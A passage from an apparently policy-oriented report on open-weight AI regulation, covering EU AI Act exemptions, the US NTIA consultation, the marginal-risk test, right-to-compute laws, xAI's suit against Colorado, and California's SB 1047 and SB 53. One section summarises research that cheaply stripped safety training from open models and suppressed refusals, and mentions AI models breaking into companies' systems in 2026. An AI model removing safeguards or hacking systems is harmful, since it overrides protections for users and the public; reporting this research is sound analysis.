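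The French startup Mistral, which had published the weights of its first model, lobbied too. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, and the final compromise in December exempted open models below a certain level of risk.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* identifies four provisions:

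| Provision | What it lifts | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | The whole act, for open-source AI systems | High-risk systems, banned practices, and systems such as chatbots that must identify themselves as AI |
| Article 25(4) | Written agreements between suppliers of open-source components and makers of high-risk systems | General-purpose models |
| Article 53(2) | Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Models with systemic risk |
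| Article 54(6) | The duty of non-EU developers to appoint a representative in the EU | Models with systemic risk |

If a small company publishes a general-purpose model under the Apache license, along with its architecture and instructions for use, the European Commission's *Article 53* does not require it to keep a technical file for regulators or prepare an information pack for other businesses. The company must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* notes, releasing a model under an open license does not necessarily reveal much about the data. The act therefore already accounts for this part of the complaint about open-washing.

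The EU AI Act is looser about what counts as open. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, objects that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. The European Commission narrowed the gap in July 2025 with non-binding guidelines on how it will enforce the law. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a developer that makes money from a model cannot claim the exemption. The guidelines also exclude licenses that allow only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's did.

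The act's exemptions for open general-purpose models do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so publishing its weights would not have exempted the company. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the models' dangers and report serious incidents, whatever the license. The exemptions therefore save smaller developers some paperwork but do not cover the most powerful open models, which people worry about most.

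Two models that Meta released in 2026 show how the rules can treat one company's products differently. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, describes the exemption as rewarding a company that opens lesser models and closes its best. That description fits Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released under the Apache license in August. It is a poorer fit for Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that Meta released in October under its own license "with limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If those terms make some companies pay or ask permission, the license probably fails the Commission's test, and Meta would owe the full documentation even if the model fell below the threshold for systemic risk.

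### The American consultation on open weights

The United States came closer to restricting open models than to exempting them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful open-weight models. The order acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" but warned that users could remove safeguards. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024 and received more than 300.

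The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed restrictions, arguing that open models let small companies compete with large ones and that nobody had shown them to be more dangerous than closed models. The firm had invested in Mistral, so restrictions would have hurt its portfolio. Meta described the benefits of its Llama releases and urged the agency to compare them with what people could already do with other tools. Mozilla, which is owned by a nonprofit foundation and had no leading model to sell, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It had already organized a statement, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called for openness as a means to safety and warned that hasty rules could concentrate power. Civil-society groups and academics joined it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

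In July 2024 the NTIA recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. The government would collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance and prepare to act if the risks grew. The agency thought there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), two Andreessen Horowitz officials, present the result more simply in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, as a turn against alarmism. They are right that the NTIA questioned many claims of danger. But it recommended continued monitoring, which is weaker than an endorsement, and based that recommendation on evidence from 2024.

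Nobel and colleagues criticize the agency for considering almost nothing except weights. Biden's order had asked about weights, so the focus was not entirely the agency's choice. But because of that focus, the consultation gave Congress little guidance on whether to require open data, which researchers need at least as much as weights.

### What supporters and critics say about releasing weights

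Supporters of open models first argue that they increase competition. Ramaswamy and Perault cite an estimate that buyers who switched from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved $25 billion. The estimate covers what customers pay, not any harm from misuse. Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's experiments on a model that will not change or disappear, and they let users keep data on their own computers. Nobel and colleagues mention a study in which Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at diagnosing difficult cases from a Boston hospital. A hospital could run such a model itself without sending patients' records to a technology company.

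Open models also make their users more independent. Anthropic could not have switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 if customers had downloaded the models. A European business may reasonably prefer a weaker model that no foreign government or supplier can withdraw.

The safety case against releasing model weights begins with the same fact. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can correct it, suspend a user or shut the model down, but it cannot recall released weights, monitor how strangers use them or repair the copies.

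Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues spent less than $200 on fine-tuning to undo most of the safety training in a version of Llama 2, while keeping its general abilities. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that they could suppress refusals in many open chat models by changing a single direction in the models' internal computations, without further training. The makers of WormGPT, a tool that helps criminals write phishing emails and malicious software, built it on the open model GPT-J.

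A developer can do better by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material and performed about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered text. But a user could still supply the information in a prompt or through a search tool. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model that writes good code has to learn much of what an attacker needs.

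Both sides have commercial interests. Ramaswamy and Perault recall that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate that attackers could repurpose open models for biological weapons. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a ban on open ones would remove some of its competitors. Readers therefore have a reason to examine his claim, just as Andreessen Horowitz's investments give them a reason to examine the opposite one. The experiments on removing safeguards can be judged regardless of anyone's motive.

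### The marginal-risk test

Most people in this debate agree that someone will misuse open models, but they disagree about how much misuse releasing the weights adds. The marginal risk test compares the danger after release with the danger that would exist anyway, since people can use search engines, textbooks and closed models.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should:

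1. identify a specific threat;
2. estimate the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied it to two threats. They thought open models added little risk at the time from software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because defenders could use the same tools. The added risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators had made such pictures easy to make and the victims had few defenses. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of the steps and so could not show whether openness increased the risk.

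OpenAI used a version of the test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling, but scored slightly higher than other open models in biology. This tested the worst case instead of relying on the model's safeguards, but OpenAI was judging its own product and could not try everything a determined attacker might.

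How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. An open model that does not refuse dangerous requests may add a great deal of risk compared with a closed model that does, but one more American release adds almost none if people can already download an equally capable Chinese model. The second comparison has become more relevant. Ramaswamy and Perault report that Chinese open models supplied up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, and that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face passed 700 million in January 2026. American restrictions would not reach those models.

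But every developer can make this argument in turn. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, and the total danger can rise even though no single release seems to matter. To avoid this, a government would have to limit the total, as the EU's threshold roughly does, and persuade other governments to observe the limit.

The risks being compared have also changed since the NTIA's report. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months, so a dangerous ability in a closed model is likely to appear soon in an open one, which nobody can switch off. In the summer of 2026, AI models, including Meta's, broke into other companies' systems at least three times, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause on advanced AI, told Chan and Ortutay (2026) in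 *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Those models were closed, so keeping weights secret did not prevent the break-ins. But the break-ins showed that the hacking risk is no longer hypothetical, and Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate from 2024 needs to be redone.

Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the company's internal thresholds for release. It published a summary of the results and promised the full evaluation report later, so outside experts could not examine that report before Meta published the weights.

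### Whether firms kept to the principle

OpenAI was founded in 2015 with a promise to share its research freely. By March 2023 it was withholding even the size of GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* of the early policy, "Flat out, we were wrong," and cited safety and competition as reasons for the change. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that OpenAI might be on "the wrong side of history" about open source. Seven months later, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models but kept its best models closed.

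In February 2024, weeks after EU governments had approved the final text of the AI Act, Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, suggested that the story of a European open-source champion had been a front for American lobbying. Mistral still published smaller models openly, however, and in December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache license. It seems to have been experimenting with ways to earn money rather than permanently abandoning a principle.

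Meta has changed its position most often. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which argued that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He wrote that Meta could do this because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as systems approached superintelligence. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from its earlier strategy.

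In August Zuckerberg again argued for open source in a 6,500-word essay. According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to remove "the hurdles" facing American open models. One of his requests was to protect distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Meta had used distillation to make Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark, but the freedom he defended would also cover distilling a competitor's model.

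On October 12 Meta launched Muse Wonder, its most capable model, without publishing the weights. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open and praised "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home", which is close to the first of Stallman's four freedoms. The same day its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that for reasons of safety and capability "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models." Constantin contrasts this with Zuckerberg's remark, five weeks earlier, that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Wang's statement only partly contradicts Zuckerberg's, because Meta lets customers use Muse Wonder through its own services. But critics of open release had given much the same reasons as Wang for years.

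More capable models are a good reason for an honest change of mind about openness, but Meta's business also changed. By 2026 it was selling access to its models, so the premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer held. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, but they can see that a company's support for openness may last only as long as it suits the company's products.

Fight for the Future (2026), which campaigns against Meta, said it "unfortunately" had to agree with Zuckerberg about open source. Its lawyer Matt Lane told Chan and Ortutay that people need open models to defend voting and benefits systems against AI-assisted hacking, but that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models.

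The form of the legal benefit matters more than the advocate's sincerity. The EU's exemption applies to particular models, so Meta can claim it for Muse Glimmer but not for Muse Wonder. When an appeal to open source helps defeat a whole bill, as it did with California's SB 1047 in 2024, developers of closed models also escape the rules.

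## The right to compute and the federal effort against state AI laws

American supporters of a "right to compute" want statutes that make a state justify almost any limit on owning or using computers. This protection would be broader than Europe's open-source exemptions, which excuse certain models from certain duties. A company that invokes a right-to-compute statute does not have to persuade a judge that its model or data is speech, because the legislature has already chosen a strict test. President Trump's administration has adopted the companies' arguments against state AI laws and challenged some of those laws in court.

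### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it, and the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, promoted it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) opens with a finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use "technological tools, including computational resources".

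The act lets the state, its counties and its towns restrict lawful private computing only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the language of strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. The act applies it to limits on hardware, software, algorithms, networks, online services and much else, and counts permits and administrative practices as possible limits. A condition on a data center's permit might therefore have to pass strict scrutiny, when it would ordinarily face only rational-basis review.

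The act lists four interests as compelling and allows for others. The four are requiring a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, addressing fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centers. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in "public health or safety", which would have made a privacy rule harder to defend.

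A county that ordered a data center to quiet its cooling fans could rely on the nuisance exception. If it paused all new data centers because electricity bills were rising, it might have to prove that limiting those increases was a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

The act also requires a company that lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a risk-management policy that considers a recognized standard. The bill originally required a way to shut such systems down, but legislators replaced that requirement with the written policy. The company can deploy the system before writing the policy.

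No court appears to have applied the act, so its force is uncertain. It protects computing only "for lawful purposes", and the state can make a use unlawful by banning it. Its main sentence covers restrictions that infringe citizens' "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read those words to cover every restriction on computing, or only restrictions that already violate the constitution, in which case the act adds little. A later legislature can also pass an AI law that overrides the act. Cities, counties and agencies are more constrained because they cannot amend a state statute.

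The comparison with *Lochner* is loose, because in 1905 judges imposed freedom of contract on a legislature that disagreed, while Montana's legislators chose the strict test and can repeal it. But judges applying the act would again decide whether economic rules were necessary, which the Supreme Court stopped doing in the 1930s.

### The model bill and other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative nonprofit that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a nearly identical text, the *Right to Compute Act*, which omits Montana's infrastructure duty. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reported that the act was one of seven model AI policies ALEC recommended to states in March 2026.

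Supporters of a right to compute want to shift the burden of proof from citizens to government. ALEC Action, ALEC's advocacy arm, argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that citizens should not have to convince officials that a technology is lawful, and that government should address illegal conduct instead of the tool. The State Policy Network, which links conservative state think tanks, makes the same case about Colorado's 2024 AI law. With a right to compute, it argues, discrimination would remain illegal, but a small business would have a defense against extra duties that apply only because it used software.

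The burden on the state matters most when evidence is scarce. A state that wants to regulate a new kind of AI before it has hurt anyone can usually offer a plausible reason, but under a right to compute it would have to show that its rule was necessary. Supporters see this as protection against regulation based on speculation, while critics could say it makes states wait until harm occurs.

Critics also question who benefits from these bills. Gizmodo points out that they appeared as large companies were racing to build data centers and electricity costs were rising. Few proposed AI rules would affect people with home computers, though the bills' wording suggests they protect such people. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favors such laws, says Montana's guarantee covers organizations as well as individuals.

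Other legislatures have hesitated. In New Hampshire, Republican Keith Ammon sponsored a version, which NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) supported as an extension of free expression and privacy to digital tools. The state's House passed it by voice vote in March 2026 and rejected proposed safeguards for data centers and AI the same week, according to Business NH Magazine. But Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that the Senate voted on the bill in May and that it ended in interim study without becoming law. An Idaho measure failed in committee, and Ohio and South Dakota legislators considered their own bills.

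### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Unlike Montana's act, the bill would not have had judges weigh the interests at stake.

According to EPIC, forty state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators and public interest groups opposed the ban. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the ban, while the state's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

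Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defense bill.

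### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order instead created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some of the states' broadband funding, and asked federal agencies to consider national standards that might displace state ones.

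The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including those that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs" and those that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The industry was making both objections, and 18 days after the order xAI sued California over compelled disclosure of its training data. The order singled out Colorado's law, which it said "may even force AI models to produce false results" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026).

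The phrase "truthful outputs" presupposes an answer to the main question about discrimination by software. If an employer trains a screening tool on its past hiring decisions, the tool may score women lower because the employer seldom hired them. The score may correctly predict what the employer would have done, but it is not a fact about the applicant, so correcting it is not lying. A lender's model that accurately predicts defaults is a harder case, because adjusting it to equalize approval rates across groups could make its predictions less accurate.

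### xAI's speech claim against a discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age or disability. They also had to disclose how they managed the risk. Each violation could cost $20,000.

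State officials had doubts about the law from the start. Polis signed it with "reservations", Weiser called it "really problematic", and the legislature postponed it until June 30, 2026. xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026.

xAI argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its design choices for Grok express its values, as the platforms' choices about their feeds did in *Moody*. To prevent discriminatory results, the company would have to change Grok's training data, instructions or internal structure. For example, some researchers would balance the sentence "he worked as an engineer" by adding "she worked as an engineer" to the data. xAI says that such a change would alter its message and that users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.

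xAI then argues that the law depended on content and viewpoint. It burdened a model that helps to judge job applicants but not one that studies proteins. It also exempted AI used to widen an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so in xAI's view Colorado forbade only the discrimination it disliked. The company objects that the law could have covered a judge who used AI to list clerkship applicants' names and grades in a spreadsheet. It says that existing civil rights laws were a less restrictive way to stop intentional discrimination.

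The diversity exemption was the law's weakest point, much as Vermont's exceptions were in *Sorrell*. The duty also applied to makers of general-purpose models, so a change made for hiring decisions might affect the answers all users get.

But Colorado had a good reply. Civil rights law has long regulated decisions that people make with words, as Justice Kennedy's example of the "White Applicants Only" sign in *Sorrell* shows. An employer cannot defend a racially biased ranking as an opinion, and the state could argue that the company supplying the ranking software cannot either. The definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which suggests that some other law would already have prohibited the result. xAI, however, reads it to cover statistical imbalances alone.

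xAI also describes Grok in two ways that do not fit together easily. It says that Grok answers only to evidence and reason, yet it attributes Grok's design to a "viewpoint-driven philosophy". The First Amendment protects facts as well as opinions, but the more Grok resembles a measuring instrument, the less it resembles an editorial page. In its Minnesota suit three months later, xAI described Grok's images as things that users create.

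### The Justice Department joins the case

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit, and the judge agreed the same day. It was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department argued that Colorado had violated equal protection, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join cases about that guarantee. It did not rely on xAI's speech claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department feared that businesses liable for unequal results would adjust their systems by race or sex until the disparities disappeared. That argument threatens more than AI laws, because federal employment law has restricted some practices with unequal effects since the 1970s.

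The department's public language was closer to xAI's. Its statement (Justice Department, 2026) quoted one official as saying that laws like Colorado's force AI to produce "false results" and another as objecting to "woke DEI ideology".

### Colorado replaces its law

On April 27, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law or any replacement that the legislature passed that session. The order covers violations up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI.

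On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the required risk-management programs and impact assessments.

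*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes what remains of the law. A bank that uses software to help decide on a mortgage must tell applicants so. If the bank refuses an applicant, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can ask how to correct wrong personal data but cannot correct scores or predictions. EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and gives individuals no right to sue.

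xAI's suit was not the main cause of the change. A working group that Polis had convened proposed removing the duty to prevent discrimination on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued, but no legislator had introduced the proposal by then. The legal site LexBlog credits business pressure and the working group with the substance and says that the lawsuit and federal pressure affected the speed. The outcome still gave xAI most of what it wanted. The National Law Review concludes that the new law made many of its claims moot.

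The case remains open, and the court has not ruled on free speech. The Colorado Attorney General's Office proposed rules in August and revised them in October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least a year to comply, because Weiser had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the rules are ready, and xAI's next motion will come after the rules. Any remaining speech claim would probably concern required notices and explanations, which are easier for a state to defend because they are mostly facts about a company's own decisions.

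The federal campaign has continued. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that still named the Colorado law after the state had repealed it.

American officials and companies have made the same censorship charge against Europe, chiefly over the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg accused Europe of institutionalizing censorship. When the European Commission fined X €120 million that December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on American platforms. The First Amendment does not bind European governments, so the charge serves as diplomatic pressure. The charge fit this fine poorly because the Commission had penalized X over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over which posts it left up.

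### Anthropic's claim against the Defense Department

Anthropic made a different kind of speech claim in March 2026, when it sued over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, alleging that the government was punishing it for its views. The label followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and it threatened the company's business with military contractors.

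A plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech and that the government acted against it at least partly because of that speech. The government answered that the dispute concerned contract terms and national security. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction that month, reasoning that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it disliked the company's conditions. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

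Anthropic's claim did not challenge any regulation. If Anthropic wins, officials will find it harder to punish a company for criticizing them, but Congress and the states will have as much power over AI as before. xAI's theory, by contrast, would protect every developer from any rule that required changes to a model's answers.

### One national rule and the next Congress

Supporters of a national rule argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. xAI pointed out that Colorado's old law could have applied to a clinic in another state that used Grok when treating a visitor from Colorado. Polis and Weiser themselves warned in 2024 about a "state-by-state patchwork". The White House repeated the warning in a March 2026 legislative framework.

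The rules that take effect on January 1, 2027, support the complaint. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's privacy regulations cover automated decisions only at businesses above certain thresholds, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law has no size threshold, also applies to nonprofits, and covers software that influences a decision. An employer hiring in both states has to follow both sets of rules.

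The states' best reply is that Congress has offered nothing to replace their laws. Weiser criticized Colorado's law, opposed the ten-year ban and said he would go to court if the administration withheld federal money over the law. Those positions are consistent, because the ban would have prevented Colorado from trying to write a better law. The state replaced the original two years after passing it, before it had taken effect.

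A bipartisan pair of House members tried to answer that objection in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would probably displace California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but leave many laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's, in place. The First Amendment binds Congress too, so a company that defeated a state's risk-reporting requirement as compelled speech could use the same argument against the federal requirement.

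Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A bill that only blocked state laws is unlikely to pass, since that approach failed even when Republicans controlled both houses. Trump can veto a bill that leaves the states free to add their own rules, so a law would probably have to trade federal duties for developers for limits on the states, as the June draft did.

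## What these arguments changed in AI safety bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are milder, and mostly require developers to publish the precautions they have chosen. Congress may override both laws. Opponents of SB 1047 had invoked free speech, open source, the cost to business and federal power. Public documents show which of these arguments legislators and the governor answered, although lobbyists may have made others in private.

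### SB 1047 from introduction to passage

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April required safeguards from developers of powerful models and from the companies that supply their computing power. It also created a state body to oversee them. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

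The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. It covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

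Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required a company to have a policy, disclose it and follow it, but the release ban went further than his summary.

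Opponents won changes at two points. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a kill switch into models that strangers would download. In June the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled, and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". It also reserved a seat on the oversight board for that community. The committee also removed a clause under which developers would certify a model as safe before training it, after the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

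In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with significant amendments, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Legislators removed the threat of perjury charges over safety certificates, dropped a planned regulatory division and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic, which had asked for revisions in July. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August.

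### What the opponents wrote

Many opponents argued that the federal government should set AI safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta took this position, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked for a national approach, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter had not criticized any of the bill's provisions.

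Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 would violate the Constitution, which courts read to forbid state laws that burden trade between states out of proportion to their local benefits. The firm also said the bill would cover developers that did no business in California. This argument concerns the division of power between the states and the nation, not companies' rights.

Other objections were economic. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned of harm to innovation, California's economy and American leadership. A joint letter from NetChoice (2024), TechFreedom and others urged the state not to follow Europe's "tech-skeptical lead". Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, expected the training threshold to cover startups soon. It cited 1990s export controls on supercomputers, whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed.

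A wider group raised the open-source objection. Mozilla (2024) wrote with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They thought making developers control what users do with open models would damage users' privacy. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill's liability rules incompatible with open-source software. In a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models and that no entrepreneur would build on a model its maker could switch off.

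Lofgren wrote in August, two months after the committee had narrowed the shutdown duty. Her complaint still had some basis, because the new wording exempted only modified or copied versions outside the developer's control, and not the original model, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed.

The speech objection was rarer. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint" on code in its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* and predicted a First Amendment lawsuit. It cited *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 case on indecent material online, and *Brown*, the video game case. Neither decided whether code is speech, and the encryption cases would have supported the group's claim better. In the statement the Assembly committee quoted, the group argued instead that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal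 officer made no First Amendment claim in 14 pages, although he cited *Reno* in a footnote on the chilling effect of vague laws.

### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous (Newsom 2024). He also said it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He mentioned the danger to innovation but not free speech or open source. The closest he came was crediting California's lead in AI partly to its "intellectual freedom".

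Newsom's veto message gives some support to the cost argument. It gives less to the federal argument, since he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He feared that the bill's thresholds would miss small companies, whereas Andreessen Horowitz feared that they would cover too many.

Newsom's wording most clearly matches Lofgren's letter. She supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and he used the same phrase to describe federal work on AI safety. Both also wrote that the field was in its infancy. These matches suggest that her argument about weak evidence reached the governor's office, but he did not take up her argument about open source.

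Newsom's other decisions that month also count against a free-speech explanation. He signed the training-data law that xAI later challenged as compelled speech, and an election deepfake law that a federal judge mostly blocked within weeks.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report favored publishing safety information, reporting accidents and having outsiders evaluate models. They compared AI companies to tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about smoking. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025.

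| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for the largest models |
| Testing | Assessment before release; outside audits | No required tests; developers describe their own | Developers describe their tests in a safety protocol |
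| Publication | Redacted safety records | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Redacted safety protocol |
| Liability | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30%, for actual harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Open models | No exemption; release ban if risk is unreasonable | No exemption; same publication duties | No exemption; release ban if risk is unreasonable |

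New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments adopted the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, drew heavily on that law's disclosure duties, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Which changes came from a rights argument

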